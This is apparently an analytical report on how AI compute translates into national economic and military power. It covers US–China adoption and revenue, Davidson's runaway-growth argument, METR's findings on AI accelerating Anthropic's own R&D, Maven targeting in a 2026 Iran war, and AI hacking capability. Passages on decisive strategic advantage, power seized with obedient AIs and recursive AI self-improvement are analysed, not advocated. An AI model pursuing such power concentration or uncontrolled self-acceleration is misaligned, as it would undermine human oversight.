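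Much of the disagreement over AI's economic effect concerns the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks affected, about 4.6 per cent, by an average cost saving of about 14 per cent. Late in 2025 Anthropic, extrapolating from how people use its Claude models, estimated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Over a decade that comes to nearly 20 per cent, about thirty times Acemoglu's figure, although his is for total factor productivity rather than labour productivity.

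Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate. But Acemoglu's estimate predates reasoning models and AI agents that now carry out long tasks, so the share of tasks it assumes is probably too low.

### Who uses AI, and how much

Microsoft's study found that 16.3 per cent of people in the countries it covered used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1 per cent in the first half. At that pace, half the people in those countries would be using it in about fourteen years. The measure counts someone who asks one question the same as someone who runs agents all day, so it is a poor guide to how much work AI does.

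In a European Central Bank survey of more than five thousand companies, also from late 2025, 27 per cent did not use AI, 33 per cent used it infrequently, 31 per cent moderately and 7 per cent significantly. The obstacle the companies named most often was a lack of AI skills, followed by systems that don't work together. This is close to what Ding would predict. These companies would experience a compute shortage as higher prices or usage limits, which were not their main complaint.

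Public trust may also affect how AI spreads. In an October 2025 Edelman poll, 87 per cent of Chinese respondents said they trust AI, compared with 32 per cent of Americans (Fortune, 2026). Trust should make staff and customers more willing to try AI, but companies still have to learn how to use it well.

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialised pulled away from the rest. Productivity data showed no such divergence by the spring of 2026. Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in March that American productivity had begun to rise four or five years earlier, before generative AI, and that the effects of generative AI had barely started to appear. Research at the Dallas Federal Reserve found that since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, total American employment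 had grown by about 2.5 per cent, while employment in computer systems design and related services had fallen by 5 per cent. AI was apparently replacing people in a few occupations. Models have improved a great deal since then, and official statistics will take time to reflect this.

### Revenue in the United States and China

Revenue is a better sign of serious use than the number of users, because it shows what customers will pay for AI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Zhang Yaqi (2026), on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the figures as of September. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year and OpenAI about $40 billion, while the six Chinese firms together were earning about $11 billion, including about $4 billion at ByteDance, the largest earner among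 them.

The revenue ratio is close to the compute ratio, which appears to support Heim, though the true revenue gap is somewhat smaller. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic counts the full price of its sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba cover mostly sales of model access and leave out what AI adds to their advertising and shopping businesses.

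Revenue also understates how much people use Chinese AI. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, most of whom pay nothing. Chinese companies release most of their models with open weights, so other firms can sell the same model for less. When Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash in August, the company began with 88 per cent of the model's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models. Within 20 days its share had fallen to 22 per cent, although use of the model had grown by 17 per cent. Zhang adds that only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. Fortune (2026) reports that the five most used models on OpenRouter in mid-July were all Chinese. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around on price, so its figures probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market.

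A factory gains as much from a free model as from one it pays for, so China's economy can gain a lot from AI even if AI revenue is low. But low revenue makes it harder for Chinese companies to buy more chips. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that 13 large Chinese companies will spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, while American data-centre investment will reach about $800 billion. Revenue from Chinese AI models covers less than 8 per cent of the Chinese spending, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue alone equals about 13 per cent of the American investment.

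Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, thinks finance will probably constrain China more than chips will in the long run. In the first half of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 16 billion yuan more than their businesses brought in. American companies are also under financial strain, but they can borrow heavily on the bond market, which Chinese AI firms have not yet used. A country's stock of compute thus depends partly on how much its customers will pay for AI, and Heim's mechanism can't continue without substantial adoption.

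### AI Plus and the factory floor

The Chinese government has made spreading AI through the economy its official strategy. In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "AI Plus" plan to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, transport, energy and public administration. The plan sets a target of 70 per cent penetration for AI agents, applications and devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by the end of the decade. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), calls these targets vague and hard to quantify. In the Asia Policy roundtable, Victor Seow, a historian of technology, warned that states often overstate how well a technology has spread. Officials under pressure to meet the targets could count software that nobody uses.

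China's factories are a better sign of how well it can spread AI through its economy than its targets are. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, and the United States installed about 34,000. Most of these robots repeat programmed movements and use little AI. The Soviet Union gained little from having more robots than the United States in 1985, but Chinese factories sell their products all over the world, a much harder test of whether the robots are useful.

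A RAND study of 1,181 AI developers, reproduced in Zhou's *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (2026), found American companies concentrated in software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity. Chinese companies were more often in robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing and energy. Goujon and colleagues rate China dominant in connected devices, including industrial robots and drones, and the United States and its partners dominant in cloud computing and digital applications and services.

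*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that cheap open models are helping China to put AI into factories, logistics and robots. If that is right, China could gain a lot from AI without closing the gap in data centres, because robots and cars do much of their computing on small onboard chips. Developers still need large data centres to train the models that control these machines.

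### When chips are the limit and when adoption is

At recent rates, more compute and better algorithms together increase the amount of AI work the world can do at today's quality about sevenfold each year. The number of AI users is growing far more slowly. If they kept using AI as they do now, mostly to ask questions and draft text, chips would soon be plentiful, and adoption would limit AI use almost everywhere. Even China's small stock of compute can serve hundreds of millions of chatbot users.

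Agents that work for hours can make demand for compute grow much faster than supply. According to Epoch AI, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, has recently been doubling about every month. If that continued for a year, their use would grow about four-thousandfold, while the supply of compute would grow sevenfold. In work like this, where AI does most of the job and the users already have the skills, compute becomes the limit within months. Programming is likely to be the first large occupation to reach that limit, and other desk work may follow as agents improve.

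The United States therefore gets most of the benefit of its chips in software and research, where its companies are already strong. Extra chips will do little for a hospital or a building firm until its work has been reorganised. According to Goujon and colleagues, China's leading model builders have repeatedly said that limited access to compute is a core constraint. Tencent's investment fell in 2025 because it could not get enough chips. The shortage is less likely to affect Chinese factories and offices, which mostly need cheap models and people who can install them.

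If China's productivity keeps pace with America's over the next few years despite the gap in compute, that will count heavily against Heim's argument. If the United Arab Emirates gets large gains from its planned campus with few engineers of its own, that will count against Ding's.

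## Whether an early lead can grow until no rival can catch up

So far, rivals have been able to wear down a lead by copying, building or waiting. Some researchers expect advanced AI to change that, because a country could use each gain from AI to reach the next one sooner. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, which an actor has if its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". That is far more than ordinary strategic advantage, which is a greater ability to get one's way. The United States never had a decisive strategic advantage, even between 1945 and 1949, when it had the world's largest economy and the only atomic bombs.

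### Growth that feeds on itself

Tom Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether a country could gain a lead that no rival can close peacefully, just through economic growth. Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, doubling about every thirty years, and two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks steady growth could end once AI and robots can do all kinds of work. A country could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output, and growth would keep speeding up. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

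The essay's equation for an economy of this kind is

Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − k Y0 t)

where Y0 is the starting output, t is time and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment the economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. The table uses k = 0.01, starting sizes of 2 and 1, and years as the unit of time.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share | Growth rates |
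|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 2% and 1% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 4% and 1.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 to 1 | 86% | 10% and 1.7% |
| 49.5 | 200 | 2.0 | 101 to 1 | 99% | 200% and 2% |

The smaller economy needs fifty years to reach the size at which the larger one started, and under this equation it stays exactly fifty years behind. The gap in output still widens, because fifty years of growth add more and more output. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so it can only describe a period before energy, materials or the limits of technology slow growth.

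Davidson also gives a version of the argument without infinities. A country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 per cent. If both economies later double every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson then tests the argument against four objections, beginning with trade. Countries that trade freely grow roughly as one economy, so the relevant size is the trading bloc's. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the rest traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave everyone else behind.

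Davidson finds it plausible that AI could take the United States past half of world output, by analogy with Britain, whose share rose from 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. Multiplying the present ratio of American output to everyone else's, 1 to 3, by eight gives 8 to 3, or about 73 per cent of the total. The same calculation for China gives two thirds. The analogy is weak, since Britain took four centuries and still reached only 8 per cent. Davidson also considers an alliance. By the essay's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5 per cent of world output, so losing Australia alone would take them below half.

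The next objection is that no country makes everything it needs, and chips are the obvious example. Davidson replies that if ending trade cut everybody's output to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and at such growth rates it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. But Davidson assumes that both sides lose the same proportion. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost three quarters of its production and the others lost half of theirs, the leader's share would fall to 43 per cent. American AI depends so heavily on Taiwanese factories and Chinese minerals that an unequal loss is easy to imagine.

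### Copying, secrecy and precedent

Davidson finds the third objection, the diffusion of technology, the most serious. Followers can copy technologies that the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did during their years of rapid growth. Even OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model, o1, made such systems much easier to reproduce, because it included a chart of how performance rose with the compute spent on each answer. Rivals can also distil models they can query, and take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

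The leader could get past the first two objections by being large enough and accepting a temporary loss. To stop diffusion, its government would have to prevent its own companies from making profitable deals. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to rent their systems to manufacturers abroad. A German manufacturer, for example, would use them to build the new machines in Germany. Both companies would gain, but Germany would also learn something that helped it catch up, and neither company would bear the harm to the American lead. Davidson thinks a government might block such deals if a small group seized power and ran the state with obedient AIs, or if a bloc led by the United States extended today's chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Otherwise, Davidson expects a lot of diffusion.

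Some readers of the essay replied that secrecy would be much easier once AIs did the research. Hardly any human would know anything worth leaking, and a human spy could not get a job among the AIs doing research in a data centre. A rival's human engineers would still need months to take a product apart and imitate it. If the leader's research ran a hundred times faster than today's, it would make fifty years of progress at today's pace in six months, and the copy would be obsolete before it was finished.

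Davidson answered that rivals would have AI too, which should speed up copying as much as inventing. He also argued that more technology spreads through sales and publications than through spies. I find it hard to see how either side could settle this without making assumptions about how good the rivals' AI would be.

Rivals currently have good AI, since the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months. But here too, the gap can widen even if the lag stays constant. The amount of AI work available at a given quality has recently grown about sevenfold a year, so a seven-month lead gives the leader about three times as much. If the pace doubled, to sevenfold every six months, the same lead would give it nearly ten times as much.

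The last objection is that outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the rest, and anyone who foresees this may refuse to start. Davidson gives this objection less weight, because a shared ideology might hold a bloc together and a single country's government can stop a region from breaking away. America's allies might be more worried, since the United States would produce about half of the bloc's output and could leave them behind next.

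Even a country with 99 per cent of world output might not keep that share, because followers could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming energy and materials in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim much more than 60 per cent of those resources.

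### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

The feedback loop Davidson describes involves the whole economy and requires robots as well as software. AI companies may already have a narrower loop, in which they use models to help build better models.

The best evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, which sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. The team tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

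Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which research often lacks. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 per cent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could speed up other developers.

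Even so, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

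Anthropic also introduced its own measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By this measure, its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages. One copy of Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and another rated the task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" means that the model does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The share was under 1 per cent in February, and no task had reached full autonomy by August. The measure relies on Claude to rate Claude, and it records who does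 the work but not how much faster the work goes.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

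The feedback has therefore probably begun in at least one company, though outsiders can't measure its strength precisely. By mid-2026 it had not visibly widened the gap between countries, although Anthropic had been speeding up for months. Chinese developers may be speeding up too, or the American gains may be in models that companies have not released.

### How far compute limits the feedback

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that bigger training runs and better algorithms each used to contribute half of progress, and that only algorithmic improvement has sped up. Algorithms must then improve three times as fast as before to double the total. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.

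Better algorithms need both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so for progress to have sped up two to three times, labour must have grown roughly four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate of the growth in labour to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times, though people are poor judges of this.

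On these figures, a tenfold gain in labour buys only a doubling of progress, largely because the experiments still need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a similar formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Ten times as much labour with the same research compute makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. A company with faster researchers would want to give them more chips, and Tadepalli calculates that accounting for those extra chips cuts AI's share of the acceleration to under half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about the chips used to run experiments.

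The formula also gives a rough estimate of the value of a national lead in compute. With equal labour and seven times the research compute, one country's software would progress 2.4 times as fast as the other's. If AI did all the research, labour would grow with compute too, because AI researchers run on chips, and the leading country's software would progress seven times as fast. Automating research would thus make a larger stock of chips more valuable than it has been so far. The sevenfold figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that each extra AI researcher is as useful as the last, that the follower copies nothing, and that the leading country's companies pool their chips.

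Romeo Dean's April 2025 compute forecast for the scenario *AI 2027* projected that, at the end of 2027, the leading company would use about 6 per cent of its compute to run a million very fast AI researchers and about 35 per cent for their experiments. The company would have 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, and all of China would have about 12 per cent, increasingly pooled in one national project. In that case the company's lead over China in compute would be less than two to one, and most of its advantage would have to come from having started earlier.

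### What rivals could do first

In the worked example, the larger economy is only three times the size of the smaller one at the halfway point, so the smaller one has decades to act. In reality, the time available would depend on how fast factories and robots could multiply. Davidson considers a single company that owns $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. The company would need nine doublings to overtake everyone else. That would take nine months at one doubling a month, or nine years at one doubling a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period soon after AI can match people at all work.

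Nine years would give other governments time to tax the new factories on their soil, form a trading bloc or pay for a crash programme of their own. Suppliers also have leverage. If the company in second place were only a few months behind, ASML could refuse the leader's terms and wait to deal with that company instead.

Rivals could also use force, a possibility Davidson deliberately sets aside. Governments have gone to war because they expected to be weaker later. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's rearmament would soon make it too strong to beat, and Japan attacked in 1941 knowing that American shipbuilding would shortly leave its navy far behind. Both lost, but their enemies also suffered enormous losses. The Soviet Union instead responded to the American nuclear monopoly with spies and a crash programme, and had its own bomb within four years.

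Nuclear weapons make it less urgent for some rivals to strike. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and a thousand times that of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country. Davidson thinks a large enough technological lead would eventually let a state disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, and a rival government that agreed would have a reason to act while its arsenal still worked.

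A rival would have to judge the lead from outside, where it can see data centres by satellite but not unreleased models. Anthropic has also withheld the best evidence of how fast it is moving. The rival could attack over a lead that was about to close, or wait too long because it saw only public models. Cotra notes that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration gives superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, within a year. A government that believed this would think it had only months to decide, while one that trusted METR's lower factor of 1.4 could reasonably wait for more evidence.

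## Turning AI into military power

Whether rivals have reason to fear a country's lead in compute depends largely on how much military strength the lead brings. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that authoritarian states will gain the tools for "military dominance abroad" if they pull ahead in AI. Clancy and Naugle compare AI with combat aircraft, where a few modern jets can do well against many jets three generations older. Unlike a new jet, which a pilot can take into battle, a model is of no use to an army until somebody connects it to sensors, weapons and the people who give orders.

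### What it takes to adopt a new weapon

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much the armed forces must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required extensive reorganisation. Britain built the first ones, but the United States and Japan made much better use of them, and the Soviet Union never built a comparable fleet. Nuclear weapons were also very expensive but required less reorganisation.

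Horowitz applied the theory to AI in a 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. AI comes mostly from commercial companies, so other states can often buy or copy it, and a military lead based on it may be short. The exceptions would be purely military systems, especially ones that need enormous amounts of computing. On this theory, a state with many chips should expect a lasting lead only in uses that its rivals can't rent or download, and only if its armed forces are willing to reorganise.

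In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle puts more weight on how armies fight than on their weapons. Since about 1918, the best armies have survived modern firepower by spreading out, using cover and moving in small groups while other units fire on the enemy to stop them shooting back. Better weapons do much more damage to troops who don't fight this way. In July 1944, for example, a British offensive in Normandy with far more tanks and aircraft stalled against a deep, well-hidden German defence. Biddle's theory suggests that AI will help a compute-rich state most against an enemy who masses forces in the open, and less against one who hides, which doesn't require chips.

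Michael Beckley traced success in battle mainly to income per head, and found that differences in education and culture did not matter once he accounted for income. If this holds for AI, the United States should turn models into fighting power more easily than China because its income per head is higher, a reason that has little to do with chips.

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) split a military decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blur in a photograph is a missile launcher. Judgement means deciding what matters, including whether destroying the launcher is worth the risk to the houses beside it. Good data and good judgement are used alongside prediction, so they become more valuable as AI makes prediction easier. The table shows which tasks Goldfarb and Lindsay think suit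 machines.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goal** | Machines can take over (logistics, administration) | Machines make dangerous mistakes (hitting the wrong target) |
| **Hard judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

Most wartime decisions involve bad data, hard judgements or both. An enemy will also change the problem once AI gets good at solving it, for instance by poisoning the data or by attacking the other side's alliances and public support. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars between AI-equipped forces to be long, and they repeat in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI will make people more important in war. They wrote before today's language models, which can draft plans as well as recognise objects, so some tasks have probably shifted from people to machines since then,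 though people still decide what a war is for.

### Maven in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, American forces used Maven, a targeting system built by the data company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have hit without it.

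Maven puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other intelligence on a single map. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target. An officer checks the box, compares nearby aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. Officers used to do this with eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

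In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people, known for its efficiency, in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed a larger gain. He said that a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and took one person two weeks in 2026, according to an opinion piece in Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, reports that Sankar also called Iran the first large combat operation that AI made much more productive. Palantir has an interest in promoting this view, but the exercise results are consistent with it.

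American forces could not keep up the pace of the first day. The table combines CSIS's figure with one from the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* and a White House total reported in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| First 100 hours | nearly 2,000 | about 480 |
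| First 38 days | over 13,000 | about 340 |

A Rudaw article cites a Washington Post report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day once it included large language models, up from fewer than 100 before AI. If so, it could handle about fifteen times as many targets as American forces struck on an average day, and something else limited the number of strikes, probably aircraft, munitions or the number of targets worth hitting. The first day's total also reflects preparation, since the United States had spent weeks moving forces into the region and planners had probably chosen most of the first targets long before the war began.

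Compute does not seem to have been the limit either. CSIS's figures imply that Maven had roughly 80,000 users in 2026, a tiny fraction of a popular chatbot's user base. A country with a small fraction of America's chips could run a system of this size, and NATO allies already use Maven itself.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Klare says it killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the number of children at about 120.

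The building had once been part of a military base. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school, and that it had gone onto an AI-generated target list without enough human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that human error was to blame and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

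These accounts are closer than they sound. An out-of-date map would mislead a human analyst as easily as a machine, and Goldfarb and Lindsay describe this combination of a clear goal and bad data as dangerous. It is not known whether a larger staff would have noticed the mistake. If 20 people handled 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleeping, each target would get less than half an hour of one person's time. With 2,000 people, each would get 48 hours. Nobody has said how many people checked the Iranian targets or how long they had, and if planners listed the school weeks in advance, haste on the day was not the cause.

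In *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, analysts at the British think tank RUSI worry that armed forces will trade human consideration for speed as such tools become routine. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because people tend to trust the machine's output. An army can avoid this by using some of the time AI saves to check targets, but it then gives up some of the speed.

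### How far the war met its aims

The first four rows of the table are the objectives President Trump set out on 2 March, as listed in Axios' *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (2026). The fifth aim came later, because the Strait of Hormuz was open until the war began. The results are from late August and come mainly from the Associated Press report *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war* (Price, 2026).

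| Aim | Position after six months |
|---|---|
| Destroy Iran's missiles and its ability to make them | Mostly met. Trump claimed 90 per cent of missiles and launchers destroyed in March, then 82 per cent of missiles in May, and Iran could still attack ships |
| Destroy its navy | Met, though small armed boats still harassed ships and laid mines |
| Make sure it never gets a nuclear weapon | Unresolved. About 440 kg of enriched uranium probably lay under three bombed sites |
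| Stop it arming groups abroad | Not met. Hezbollah, in Lebanon, refused to disarm |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz | Not met. About 20 per cent of the world's oil had passed through it |

The United States did well where it could get what it wanted by destroying things, but badly where it needed Iran's agreement. Removing the uranium, for example, required either Iran's consent or a large and dangerous ground operation. The government also survived, although bringing it down had been one of the main goals, according to NPR's *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched*. The attackers had killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and dozens of other leaders on the first day. Trump had expected the war to last four to five weeks, but it was still going on in early December. The Pentagon estimated in November that it had cost $48.3 billion.

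Analysts disagree about who is winning the Iran war. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, wrote in July that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace. The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn't Win the War* argues that Iran is losing in the long run and that the allies should consolidate their gains. CSIS's *Who Is Winning the Iran War?* judges Iran far weaker but able to rebuild its weapons programmes with time and money. All three views are compatible with a successful bombing campaign that did not settle the dispute.

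Iran behaved much as Goldfarb and Lindsay would have expected. It could not protect its air defences or its navy, so it turned to closing a shipping lane, which took only a few drones, mines and small boats. Ship owners and insurers avoid a strait even when it is only occasionally dangerous, and finding targets faster does little to reassure them.

One war can't show how much Maven contributed, because nobody knows how the campaign would have gone without it. American aircraft also took control of the sky quickly over Iraq in 1991 and 2003, without any such system. Faster targeting may have reduced American losses by silencing air defences sooner, or prevented Iran from rebuilding damaged units, as American officers believe. The war does show that a big lead in AI and firepower isn't always enough to make a much weaker state give in. A war between the United States and China would be a very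 different test, because both would have AI and targets would be harder to reach.

### Missiles and drones

A better targeting system uses up weapons faster. Striking 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war took at least 13,000 munitions, since each target requires at least one. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported in August that the war was draining American stocks, and military leaders called the remaining supplies dangerously low, according to The Week's *Iran*. By then the government had turned from strikes to economic pressure.

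A state with more data centres can still run out of missiles. Missiles need rocket motors, explosives, specialised parts and trained workers, and a factory takes years to expand. AI may eventually speed up weapons design and production, but for now a state's capacity to replace what it fires is a separate limit on its military power, as it was in the world wars.

The same is true of cheap drones. Dan Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told Reuters in November 2025 that the army was buying only about 50,000 drones a year, while Ukraine and Russia were each making roughly 4 million. Both countries have very little AI compute. A drone that steers itself to a target in its last seconds of flight can rely on a small onboard chip, as a factory robot can. China, which makes most of the world's commercial drones, could therefore have an advantage in drone warfare that American data centres do little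 to offset.

### The Pentagon and its suppliers

Private companies own nearly all American compute and build all the leading American models, so the armed forces have to buy AI from them. This dependence has caused problems more than once. For example, Google was an early partner in Project Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards.

In November 2024 Palantir and Anthropic announced they would bring Claude to classified networks, which made Anthropic the first frontier developer to deploy its models there. Claude then gave Maven its language abilities, such as answering questions about the battlefield and finding patterns in thousands of detections. An anonymous official at the agency that builds Maven's image-recognition models said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from image recognition.

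The partnership broke down in 2026, when the Pentagon wanted the right to "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which requires military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed early results. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to supply their own models for classified networks.

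Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, admitted that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not simply switch to another model, because fitting one into a classified system takes a lot of work. The country with most of the world's AI chips was running its main targeting system on one company's models in the middle of a war, while trying to stop using them. A state with fewer chips but more obedient companies would not have had this problem, though its models might have been worse.

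Turning AI into military power also takes money and organisation. The Pentagon has made Maven a permanent programme and asked for $2.3 billion for it and a related system in its 2027 budget. That is about 0.3 per cent of the $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest American technology companies to spend on computing in 2026. But more money would not necessarily bring faster results. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework for its wider effort to link sensors and weapons across the services, and that the services were duplicating one another's work.

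### Hacking, where compute counts for more

A cyberattack needs no missiles or factories, and much of the work consists of looking for flaws in software and trying ways to exploit them. An AI agent can do this many times in parallel, so a state can turn extra chips directly into extra attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

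1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table compares a state that can afford 10 attempts with one that has seven times as much compute.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 70 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 30% |
| 5% | 40% | 97% |
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Extra compute helps most with tasks that a model can do but usually fails at. It doesn't help if the model has no chance of succeeding, as may have been true of Kimi K3 in the browser-attack tests. It also helps less than the formula predicts when a model keeps failing for the same reason, because the attempts are then not independent.

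In April 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but no clear evidence of a practical gain in finding them. Chinese models have also trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a lead of this kind may be valuable but brief. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

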